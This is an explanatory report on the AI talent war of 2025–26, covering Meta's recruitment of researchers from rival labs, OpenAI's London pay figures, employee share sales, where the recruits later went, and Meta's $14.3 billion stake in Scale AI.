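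OpenAI's August award gives a rough idea of how much a direct response to Meta might cost. If recipients got $1 million on average, a guess based on the reported range, the award would cost about $1 billion over two years, or $125 million a quarter. Two quarterly instalments in 2025 would come to about 4% of the company's $6 billion total, so an award that mattered a great deal to its recipients would barely show in that figure.

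Stock-market filings would normally settle such questions, because companies that list their shares in the United States must publish what they pay staff in stock. Anthropic filed its listing document confidentially on 1 June 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*) and had not published a prospectus by 6 September, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. OpenAI also filed confidentially that June, and in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026.

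### OpenAI's London accounts and the effect of its valuation

OpenAI's British subsidiary has to publish accounts, and they show a steep rise in pay. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary employed an average of 110 people that year and spent £87.3 million on wages and salaries and £168 million on share-based compensation. That is about £794,000 in wages and £1.53 million in shares per person, or £2.3 million in total. The average total in 2024 was £1.1 million, according to *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, BriefTea's summary of the Guardian's report on the accounts.

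Total staff costs rose even faster, from £60.7 million in 2024 to £258 million. At £1.1 million each, the 2024 total implies about 55 employees, so the office roughly doubled in size while the average cost per person doubled. Staff costs per employee were much lower at Anthropic's London office. City AM's *Anthropic* puts them at almost £560,000, apparently for 2024.

How much of OpenAI's increase could come from its valuation alone depends on how the company sets its share awards. If it promises a new employee a fixed number of shares, the recorded cost rises with the valuation. If it instead promises £2 million of shares, a higher valuation means it hands over fewer shares, and the cost stays the same. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025. By October 2025 its valuation was $500 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in the online discussion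 *OpenAI is paying employees more than any major tech startup in history*.

If half of the £1.1 million in 2024 (£0.55 million) was share pay, as assumed in the table, share pay rose by £0.98 million per person in 2025. The true split could be different.

| How OpenAI sets its awards | Predicted share pay per person, 2025 | How much of the £0.98m rise this explains |
|---|---:|---|
| A fixed sum of money | £0.55m | None |
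| A fixed number of shares, at a $300bn valuation | £1.05m | About half |
| A fixed number of shares, at a $500bn valuation | £1.75m | All of it, with some to spare |

The middle row is a reasonable guess for a lab that sets stock grants as a number of shares, because the $300 billion valuation was the latest for most of 2025. But the result depends heavily on how much of pay is assumed to be in shares. If shares made up only a third of pay in 2024, the same calculation would explain less than a third of the rise.

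The size of the valuation effect also depends on accounting rules. British companies normally value a share award on the day they grant it and spread that cost over the vesting period. An award from early 2024 therefore keeps its original low value in the 2025 accounts however much the shares gain, and only new awards reflect the higher valuation. About half the London staff were new in 2025, so new awards would still be a large part of the total. If a company intends to settle awards in cash, it has to update their value every year, so old awards also become more expensive as the shares gain. Press coverage of the accounts does not specify which method OpenAI UK used. The usual method would put the valuation effect below the middle row, while yearly updating could push it well above.

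Meta is not necessarily responsible for whatever the valuation doesn't explain. In an office of 110 people who average £2.3 million, one extra executive or star researcher on £20 million would raise the average by about £160,000. The office also has sales, marketing and government affairs teams. According to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's report, pay varies hugely within the company, and AI researchers get the top packages. Very few people in the office probably earn close to £2.3 million.

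The wage figure may be better evidence of a real raise, since it does not depend on a valuation. An average of £794,000 is remarkably high for cash pay. The figure may include some of OpenAI's response to Meta, because staff could take the August award in cash and accounts usually count cash bonuses as wages. Measuring how much wages rose would still require a comparable figure for 2024.

### Selling shares

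Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, and may owe tax on them before then. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) describes how such sales have eased the frustration of staff who are rich on paper. Meta did not have this problem because its shares trade on a stock exchange. A researcher comparing $10 million of Meta shares with $10 million of OpenAI shares therefore had good reason to value Meta's more highly.

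OpenAI closed some of that gap in October 2025, when current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. In 2026 it arranged another sale of about $7 billion at an $852 billion valuation, according to the investor data site Sacra. Meta's offers may have made the October sale larger or more urgent, but OpenAI had been arranging sales for years. By June 2026 it had completed at least eight in five years, worth more than $9 billion to employees, and the October sale seems to account for most of that total.

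Adding each year's share grants to each year's share sales would count some shares twice and overstate the cost of the talent war. If an engineer received $1 million of shares in 2022 and sold them for $10 million in 2025, the company gave $1 million in pay, and the other $9 million is investment profit. A sale can also either help or hurt retention, since someone who has just made $10 million can afford to leave.

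Anthropic first bought back employees' shares in May 2025, at a valuation of $58 billion, just before Meta's push became visible. Investors valued the company at $350 billion by early 2026 and later at $900 billion. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the first buyback were worth about $6 million at the next. Amodei had refused to raise pay for people with offers from Meta, and his staff mostly stayed. They may have stayed out of principle, but they also made a lot of money by staying, and a rival would have had to offer a great deal to make up for the gains they would miss by leaving before the shares rose.

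Staff share sales also rose at other private companies, but by less. Wilson cites Carta figures showing that staff sold about $1.7 billion of shares in 2025, over $200 million more than in the previous two years combined. That total cannot include OpenAI's October sale, which was almost four times as large. Wilson links the growth to companies such as Stripe and SpaceX staying private for longer, which is unrelated to Meta.

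### Who gained, and which employers could not keep up

Researchers wanted by several rich labs gained the most. In the bidding example, the researcher's pay depended on what the second-highest bidder would offer, so each new wealthy bidder helps the most sought-after researchers. Meta was the most extravagant bidder in 2025, but not the only one. Microsoft took more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google that year, and xAI hired more than a dozen from Meta, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

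OpenAI's wider technical staff also gained, through the August award. There is much less evidence that Meta raised pay for people starting their careers. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, found OpenAI advertising a software engineering internship at $60 an hour, or about $125,000 a year. Many of its permanent jobs started at over $200,000, plus shares. These wages are high for young people, but without the same figures from before June 2025, it is impossible to tell whether they rose, let alone whether Meta was the cause.

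OpenAI's other shareholders bore much of the cost, since every new share for an employee shrinks their stake. They could afford it, because $6 billion in share pay is 1.2% of a company worth $500 billion. Paying in shares also leaves cash free for chips, so higher pay for researchers did not have to slow OpenAI's work, although cash bonuses and salaries do compete with other spending.

Apple is the best-documented case of an employer that could not keep up. It had plenty of money but declined to counter Meta's offer to Pang, which would have broken its pay scale. Start-ups with high valuations had one advantage over Apple, in that they could promise growth. Tim Tully, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune in 2025 that research scientists at a start-up in its fourth main funding round could get share grants of $2 million to $4 million. Younger start-ups have less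 to promise, and their founders may find it easier to join a large lab. The three founders of HumanLoop, a London start-up, joined Anthropic in August 2025, though no public evidence links their move to pay or to Meta.

There is little evidence about universities and independent safety organisations, but they are in a weak position because they have no shares to offer. OpenAI included safety engineers in its August award, which gave researchers who wanted to work on AI safety a stronger financial reason to do so at a frontier lab. Living costs weaken the position of universities and independent organisations further. IT之家 reports that the average rent for a one-bedroom flat in San Francisco was $4,400 a month in October 2026, up more than 25% in a year, and attributes the increase to high pay in AI. That is $52,800 a year, more than half of a $100,000 salary before tax.

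Meta could have caused only a small part of that rent increase, since the wealth behind it comes mostly from the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta also didn't create the gap between academic and industrial pay. In 2014, eleven years before Zuckerberg drew up his list, universities that could not spend $345,000 per researcher were already losing researchers to DeepMind.

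## Where the researchers went and whether total research effort grew

Higher pay affects competition among the labs only if it changes where researchers work or how much they get done. Most of the well-known researchers Meta hired in 2025 came from other frontier labs, so at first these hires moved researchers between labs without adding to the total. Several had left Meta by September 2026, and the rivals that lost people to Meta kept growing.

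### The hires of 2025 and their later moves

The table groups Meta's best-known hires by the employer they left. The last column includes only moves that became public, so a dash doesn't prove that someone still works at Meta.

| Employer they left | Hired by Meta | Known later moves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao, Lucas Beyer and two Zurich colleagues, Ethan Knight, Avi Verma | Knight and Verma returned to OpenAI within weeks; Yu left in August 2026 to found a company |
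| Google DeepMind | Jack Rae, Pei Sun | – |
| Anthropic | Joel Pobar | – |
| Apple | Ruoming Pang | Joined OpenAI in February 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Daniel Gross | – |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Andrew Tulloch (October 2025) | Left in September 2026, reportedly for Anthropic |
| Smaller companies | Johan Schalkwyk (Sesame), Matt Deitke (Vercept) | – |

OpenAI lost the most people, and some of them had run important teams. Fortune reported at the time that Yu had led its Perception team. EMARKETER lists Rae as a technical lead on Gemini and Pobar as Anthropic's lead on inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. Pang, Deitke and Schalkwyk were hired away from Apple and two start-ups. None of those companies was a frontier lab, so these hires added experienced people to frontier work.

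A few recruits stayed only briefly or never started. Verma withdrew before his official start date and Knight left after less than a month, according to The National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit*. Rishabh Agarwal left around the same time. Meta's spokesman replied that only Knight had belonged to TBD Lab, the small team that builds Meta's main models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). The Financial Times reported that Zhao had also threatened to return to OpenAI. His appointment as scientific lead that July may have helped keep him.

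Pang, Apple's head of AI models, left for Meta's money and stayed about seven months. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes how he ran AI infrastructure for MSL and then joined OpenAI.

Yu contributed much more to Meta. He helped set up TBD Lab and had been at the company for a year and two months when he announced, on 14 August 2026, that he was leaving to found his own. 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026) credits his team with Muse Spark, the first model MSL released, and with Meta's Muse models for images and video. He said only that the new company would work on something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring.

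### Andrew Tulloch and the $1.5 billion offer

Tulloch worked at Meta for 11 years before leaving for OpenAI in 2023, where, according to his website, he helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3. He then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, and was the most prominent of the staff Zuckerberg tried to recruit from it in 2025.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch could have reached $1.5 billion over six years, an average of $250 million a year and four times the yearly average of Deitke's package. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. The reported total assumed top bonuses and a strong share price, which may explain part of the disagreement. If a company promised $700 million in shares and the price doubled, the package would be worth $1.4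 billion, but the company could truthfully say that it never offered that much. Nobody has published the actual terms, so the $1.5 billion is best read as a disputed upper limit.

Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta in October 2025. Thinking Machines confirmed his departure and said it was for personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. What Meta eventually paid him is unknown, so claims that he took $1.5 billion, or that he refused it for good, go beyond the evidence.

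Andrew Tulloch told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving Meta after 11 months, a day after the company launched Muse, an AI agent that can send emails and shop for its users. Albergotti (2026), who broke the story in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that he had delayed his departure until after the launch. The delay matters in assessing what Meta lost, because a researcher who leaves after a release disrupts a team less than one who leaves in the middle of the work.

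The Journal reported the next day that Tulloch was joining Anthropic, citing people familiar with the move. When TNW covered the story, neither company had confirmed it and his website still listed Meta. InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) adds that he would work on model performance and inference, but it is a second-hand summary. The move is probable but not established. If it happened, Anthropic hired the most famous recruit of Meta's campaign a year after refusing to bid against Meta to keep its own staff.

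### Luke Metz and the raids on Thinking Machines Lab

Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 to help found Thinking Machines. In January 2026 he returned to OpenAI with Barret Zoph, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, an early team member. By late August he was at Meta, where he reports to Alexandr Wang, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026). Zoph moved to Google the same month, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

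TNW (2026) counted nine departures from Thinking Machines' founding group by April: five to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left in July, saying the role was harming her health. The Information reported that she then rejoined OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve later ones.

Meta hired more of the founders than any other company did, but its money was only one reason the start-up was vulnerable. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, point out that young labs struggle to match cash pay and to get enough chips, and that their shares are riskier than those of Google or Meta. OpenAI also recruited from the start-up in January, half a year after complaining loudly about Meta's poaching. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures were mainly about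 money, because OpenAI was offering "insane packages" to people who returned. The researcher suspected that OpenAI also wanted to disrupt the start-up's fundraising.

### People who left Meta

Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris the next month. He thinks Meta and its rivals will reach a dead end with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. AMI Labs works instead on "world models", systems that represent how the physical world behaves and use that representation to plan. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and doesn't expect to have a product to sell for about five years.

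LeCun's exit did little to slow Meta's main models, because he was not building them. It may have added to AI research overall, since investors put a billion dollars into an approach that Meta had been moving away from. But that money won't speed up the next chatbot or coding agent, and if LeCun is wrong about language models, it may never affect the frontier.

Meta cut other teams while it was paying to recruit star researchers. In October 2025 it eliminated about 600 jobs at MSL, a division of roughly 3,000 people that year, but spared TBD Lab. The number of jobs cut was more than 50 times the number of recruits in Zuckerberg's memo. Many of the 600 did different work from the recruits, so the two numbers can't simply be subtracted, but anyone who counts Meta's hires as growth in AI research should count these losses too. How much research was lost depends on where those people went, and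 there is no public count of that.

Experienced engineers also left by choice. Bert Maher had spent 12 years at Meta and worked on PyTorch and Triton, software that much of the industry uses to build AI models and run them on chips. He joined Anthropic within weeks of MSL's launch, The National CIO Review reported. Tony Liu, who managed teams responsible for Meta's training hardware, left after more than eight years. The new division may have prompted both departures, though Meta was losing people well before it existed. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that eleven people who wrote the original Llama paper had already left, after an average of more than five years at the company.

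### A ledger for one move

A calculation illustrates when hiring from a rival adds to total AI research and when it only moves research between companies. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI does 10 units of useful work a month, or 240 over two years if she stays, and Meta hires her. The table shows three possible results for the two companies combined. All the numbers are invented.

| Over two years | Transfer | Net loss | Acceleration |
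|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Work OpenAI loses | −240 | −240 | −240 |
| Work she could do at Meta in 24 full months | +240 | +240 | +288 |
| Time lost in moving and settling in | −20 | −60 | −24 |
| Work saved at Meta by her know-how | +20 | +10 | +40 |
| Extra work by her replacement at OpenAI | 0 | 0 | +60 |
| Change in the total | 0 | −50 | +124 |

In the transfer scenario, the researcher loses two months of work between jobs but saves Meta two months of work because she knows which methods are worth trying. In the net loss scenario, Meta keeps reorganising her team, and she needs six months to become productive. In the acceleration scenario, Meta gives her more chips, so she does 12 units of work a month instead of 10. OpenAI also replaces her with a physicist new to AI, who does 5 units a month in the second year.

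Almost half of the gain in the last column comes from the physicist. If OpenAI had hired a replacement from Anthropic instead, that part of the gain would be close to zero, because Anthropic would then have a vacancy. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026) suggests that perhaps a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale, so in the short run labs are more likely to hire from each other than to add to total research effort. Over several years, labs can train more people.

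Even a gain of 124 might not advance the frontier. Meta was behind in 2025, so a recruit would have spent part of her time rebuilding things that OpenAI already had. If this took half of the 264 units of work she does at Meta, and all of her work at OpenAI would have been new, only 132 units of her work at Meta are new to the world. Adding the physicist's 60 makes 192, which is 48 fewer than if she had stayed. Her know-how doesn't close the gap, because it only helps Meta learn what OpenAI already knew. In this example, total research effort rises but frontier progress slows.

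The real cases differ in how much work was lost. Knight stayed at Meta only briefly, so two labs lost some weeks of his work and Meta gained almost nothing. Yu's move was probably close to a transfer of effort, since he stayed long enough to ship three models. Metz changed employers twice in 2026, and if he lost two months each time, he lost four months of work even if every lab used his talents well.

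Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for AI systems, is the case that looks most like a net loss of research effort. In June 2026 MSL hired three of its founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other members of the team to make Meta's AI agents more secure (Axios, *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). By 2 October Meta had parted ways with them. A spokesman told Gold (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026) that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". Three months is about enough time to learn a new company's systems, but not to do much with them, and during that time the start-up had to manage without its founders' full attention.

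### Flows between the labs before and after the push

The retention rates that put Anthropic first and Meta last come from a May 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. SignalFire has a commercial interest in the market for start-up talent, but it published the figures before Meta's push, so they make a useful baseline. Anthropic was already attracting engineers from richer rivals. Fortune (2025) attributed this to flexible work, clear career paths, Claude's popularity with developers and the company's attention to safety.

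*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer data from Zeki, a British data company that followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Meta was therefore still gaining researchers in the year of its push, despite headlines about departures. But its ratio was lower than those of both start-ups, so its money had not made it the most successful lab at attracting and keeping researchers.

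The ratio of hires to departures can fall because a lab hires fewer people, even if its researchers are no more likely to leave. A lab that hires 570 researchers a year and loses 100 has a ratio of 5.7 to 1. If it cuts hiring to 200 and still loses 100, the ratio drops to 2 to 1. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in spring 2023 to 2 to 1 in summer 2026, and slower hiring could explain part of that.

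Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 21% went to Meta, 25% to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft were one cause of the departures. They also mentioned low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public. Most of the best-known people who left did not join Meta. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, joined OpenAI in June 2026, the Nobel laureate John Jumper joined Anthropic, and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left in August to found a start-up.

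Nolan also reports a net loss of language-model specialists at DeepMind, because they made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But more people joined than left, so the number of specialists may be growing even as their share of the staff falls. For example, if DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost.

Hiring across the ten companies grew by an average of 23% a year from 2022, according to Zeki. Moves among the ten can't explain the industry's growth in staff, so more people must have come from universities, start-ups and other technology companies. This increased total research effort, but the growth began three years before Meta's push, and we can't tell from a multi-year average whether hiring sped up in the second half of 2025. Meta's hiring from rivals was tiny by comparison, since even 50 star recruits would be about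 0.2% of the people Zeki tracks.

Meta may have had a larger influence on newcomers. A physicist or a talented student who heard about $100 million pay packages could choose AI over finance. Anyone who began a doctorate for that reason in late 2025 would still be a student at the end of 2026, so most of this effect is still to come.

### Whether the raided companies fell behind

If Meta's hiring had badly damaged OpenAI, it should have delayed OpenAI's models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, about six weeks after it lost most of the researchers Meta named. GPT-5 was behind the company's original schedule, but it was already behind in May, before Meta hired them. In July, OpenAI also postponed an open-weight model. Altman said it needed more safety tests, and it came out a few weeks later. The departures might have contributed to that delay, but there is no sign of it.

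GPT-5's prompt release is only weak evidence that the departures did OpenAI little harm, because most of the work must have been finished before the researchers left. Any damage would more likely appear in its 2026 models. By July of that year, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) described the frontier as increasingly a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had hired from both. OpenAI might have been further ahead if it had kept its old team, but losing researchers to Meta clearly didn't remove it from the leading group.

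OpenAI's growth helps explain why. Zeki estimates that its research and engineering staff grows by about 97% a year. For a technical workforce of 1,000, roughly the number who received the August award, that means almost 19 more people every week. Meta took about a dozen well-known researchers, two of whom quickly returned. Newcomers can't immediately replace someone who has trained a frontier model, so the numbers understate the loss. Still, a lab growing this fast has many people ready to take over a departing colleague's work.

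Smaller companies were less able to absorb departures, but poaching did not stop work at Thinking Machines. The company lost most of its founding group, yet it had about 100 employees in 2026, twice as many as in the summer of 2025. It released its first product in October 2025, the month Tulloch left, and in July 2026 it released Inkling, at the time the most capable open-weight model from outside China. It might have released Inkling sooner if those founders had stayed.

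Safe Superintelligence is harder to judge because it has never published a timetable. Meta hired the company's chief executive, Gross, and Sutskever took over the job. Gross was more an investor and manager than a researcher, so the direct loss to research was probably small, though Sutskever presumably had less time for science afterwards. Investors evidently still had confidence in the company, since Nvidia agreed to a partnership in July 2026 that would expand Safe Superintelligence's computing power about tenfold and planned to invest $5 billion.

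Apple fared worst, though only partly because of Meta. It had postponed its improved Siri assistant in March 2025, four months before Pang left, and in January 2026 it turned to Google's Gemini for the next generation of its models. Losing Pang can't have helped, but Apple's problem was much wider than one departure. More than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI by August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

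None of this includes the time managers spent trying to keep people. Axios notes that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who stay. In June 2025, Chen, OpenAI's research chief, spent days persuading staff to stay instead of directing research. The disruption probably lasted weeks rather than years.

### Know-how spreads even when headcount doesn't grow

When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, Meta gains her labour and her knowledge. OpenAI loses her labour but keeps most of what she knows if her colleagues know it too. Hiring can therefore spread knowledge through the industry even if it only moves labour from one lab to another.

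Meta's work on reasoning models is the clearest likely example. Meta had no reasoning models before its push, hired several people who had built them elsewhere, and released one, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It could have learned some of what they knew without hiring anyone, because DeepSeek had published the weights of R1 and an account of how it trained the model. The recruits could add practical experience, such as knowing which settings fail on a very large model and which early results are misleading. That probably saved Meta months, though no one outside the company can say how many.

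Hiring also became a more important source of such knowledge as labs published less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. A rival that can't read about a method has more reason to hire someone who has used it. Meta's push came later and didn't cause this change, but the change made the people Meta was trying to hire more valuable.

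The spread of know-how mostly helps labs that are behind. If Meta learns in six months what OpenAI already knows, users get another capable model, but the best model is no better. The best model improves only when the lab that receives the knowledge combines it with something of its own, or when a leading lab gains the knowledge. Pang's move to OpenAI and Tulloch's reported move to Anthropic could be examples of the second case, since each would take what he had learned at Meta to a lab that was further ahead.

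The movement of researchers between labs also has drawbacks. Parekh, in *AI*, argues that labs become alike when the same few hundred people work at all of them, and that a company that keeps losing staff has to start over about every eighteen months. The eighteen-month figure is his guess, but the worry about similarity is reasonable, because five labs learn less if they all try the same idea than if each tries a different one.

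The law only loosely limits what researchers can take to a competitor. California, where most of the American labs have their main offices, doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, while English courts can enforce reasonable ones against DeepMind's staff in London. Under trade-secret law, which applies in both places, researchers may take their general skills to a new job but not code, documents or confidential technical details. Apple is suing OpenAI over this boundary. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from people it was considering hiring, which would mean that information can leak even if a candidate never changes jobs. The allegation is unproven. Use of remembered information is harder to prove than copying files, which leaves traces a court can examine. For example, a researcher who remembers that an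 expensive experiment failed can simply avoid repeating it.

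## What happened when Meta bought into a data supplier its rivals used

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI were customers of Scale AI when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Within ten days of the first reports of the deal, Google was planning to move its work elsewhere and OpenAI had confirmed that it was phasing Scale out. Meta's rivals had other suppliers to turn to, and OpenAI had started leaving months earlier. Without those alternatives, the disruption could have slowed them down, because training data is one of the things labs need most.

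### What Scale sold to the labs

A lab first trains a language model on an enormous amount of text, then "post-trains" it on smaller, carefully made sets of examples so that it answers questions usefully and reasons well. Scale supplied human work for post-training. Its contractors wrote answers for models to imitate, rated the models' own answers, and wrote test questions. The company began by having large numbers of people label text and images, but by 2025 it was also paying historians, scientists and nurses for their expertise. One of these expert annotations could cost as much as $100, according to a Reuters report in Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025).

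A data supplier can learn a lot about a lab from its orders. Suppose a lab orders 5,000 chemistry problems, each with a worked solution and a marking scheme. The supplier then knows that the lab wants its model to be better at chemistry, and can see from the marking schemes what the lab counts as a good answer. If the lab also sends answers from an unreleased model for rating, the supplier can see how good that model is. A competitor with the same information could copy the marking schemes or rush out its own chemistry product.

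*Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), a post on Scale's blog, explains why the company refuses to sell data to Chinese labs. Fenkell writes that training data reflects the priorities of the labs that commissioned it and shows where American AI is heading. Google had the same reason to keep its data orders from Meta.

### The terms of the deal and Scale's promises

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that only a few of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees would follow Wang to Meta. A source in a Reuters story carried by RTÉ described hiring him as the main reason for the investment.

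Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so Meta can profit if Scale grows but can't elect directors. Meta's quarterly accounts, reproduced by Equibles, record $13.79 billion of the payment as an investment in a company over which Meta has no "significant influence". But Wang kept a seat on Scale's board while working for Meta.

*What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), a statement from Scale, promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or its customers' confidential information. It also said that Wang would have no part in daily operations and would recuse himself from board business that involved a conflict of interest. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, added in Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta, a customer since 2019, would get no preferential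 access. *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, claims instead that the agreement gave Meta priority access to Scale's data operations. This contradicts Droege, though it could mean that Scale would serve Meta first, not that Meta could see rivals' projects. Only Scale's own statements support its account of the safeguards.

Wang had run Scale until June 2025 and may have known a good deal about what Google and OpenAI had ordered. Even perfect safeguards, such as having him step aside from later board discussions, could not have erased any such knowledge. There is no public evidence that he passed any of it on to Meta, but a rival could not have checked.

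Meta had already bought a small stake in Scale in May 2024, when it and Amazon joined a $1 billion funding round, and Google kept buying from Scale afterward. So the labs tolerated a competitor as a small shareholder, and objected only when that competitor owned nearly half the company and employed its founder.

### Why Meta did not buy the whole company

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, American companies must notify the government of a large acquisition and wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. The law covers purchases of assets and voting shares, so Meta did not have to give notice when it bought non-voting shares and hired a person. It completed the investment in June, the month the first reports appeared.

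Meta also had a reason to avoid a merger review. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce American competition law, had taken it to court over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The trial ended on 27 May 2025, two weeks before news of the Scale deal broke, and the judge had yet to rule. Meta has not publicly given this as its reason for the deal's structure, which also had commercial advantages. Meta mainly wanted Wang and had little use for Scale's other 1,500 employees. An independent Scale also had a better chance of keeping Google's business, which would protect the value of Meta's stake. *Meta’s US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships*, a Reuters analysis published by InnovationAus, concluded that Meta seemed to have designed the deal to avoid cutting off rivals or looking into their operations.

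A minority stake makes a legal challenge less likely but doesn't rule one out. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) notes that regulators can investigate deals that fall short of control, though they rarely do. They can also disregard a deal structure that companies chose in order to avoid notification. David Olson, who teaches competition law at Boston College, still thought the non-voting stake gave Meta "a lot of protection" (Stanford CIS, *Meta's $14.8 billion Scale AI deal latest test of AI partnerships*).

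Other technology companies had made similar deals, often called "acquihires", before Meta. In March 2024, Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million to use its models and hired most of its staff. Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.AI that summer. More deals followed Meta's investment in Scale. In a letter to regulators, the US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) cite Google's $2.4 billion deal with the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025 and Nvidia's $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq that December. They call such arrangements de facto mergers. Meta's deal was unusual because it bought shares, while most of the others paid to license technology. Given the earlier examples, Google and Nvidia would probably have made their deals without Meta's.

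The FTC began looking harder at acquihires in January 2026, but regulators had not undone any by then, according to The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). In June, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency had become better at spotting such deals before they closed and was still studying whether its legal tools were sufficient.

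### How Google, OpenAI and others pulled back

Google had the most business to move. It paid Scale about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. In the week of the deal, it held talks with several of Scale's competitors and set out to leave all its key contracts, five people told Reuters. Google declined to comment. It had been trying to spread its work among more suppliers for over a year, and would probably have given Scale a smaller share eventually. But it had planned to raise its spending with Scale by a third, so Meta's deal very probably caused the sudden break.

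OpenAI's decision to stop using Scale had much less to do with Meta. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said just after the deal that the company would keep working with Scale because it did not want to "ice the ecosystem" over acquisitions. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that Scale supplied a small fraction of its data and that, over the previous six to twelve months, it had decided it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could offer. This explanation helped OpenAI appear untroubled by Meta, but people familiar with the matter had already told Reuters that it pulled back months before. The deal may still have turned a gradual reduction into a complete exit.

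Reuters' sources said Microsoft was also backing away from the supplier and xAI was looking for a way to leave. Neither company confirmed this, and no sums are public.

Scale may have kept or regained some of its work for rival labs. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, describes a Scale team that still helps improve models for OpenAI and Google, and writes that several clients "paused" their business after the deal. This makes it unsafe to say that both labs left for good, but the article relays reporting by Business Insider and gives no contract details, so it is unclear how much either lab buys now.

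### Scale after the deal

About a month after the deal, Scale cut 200 employees, 14% of its workforce, and ended work with 500 contractors. In a memo to staff, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*, Droege blamed the company for expanding its generative AI work too quickly and also mentioned "shifts in market demand". Losing Google would count as one, though Droege did not mention Google. Scale had also laid off a fifth of its staff in January 2023, long before Meta's push, so over-expansion is plausibly part of the explanation. By December 2025, Scale had also cut pay, and one investor compared the company to a "gutted fish".

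| | Around the time of the deal | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | About 1,500 | About 1,300 by the middle of the year |
| Annual revenue | $870 million (2024) | Target of more than $1 billion |
| Valuation | $29 billion | No newer confirmed figure |
| Chief executive | Alexandr Wang, then Jason Droege | Francis deSouza, from 10 August |

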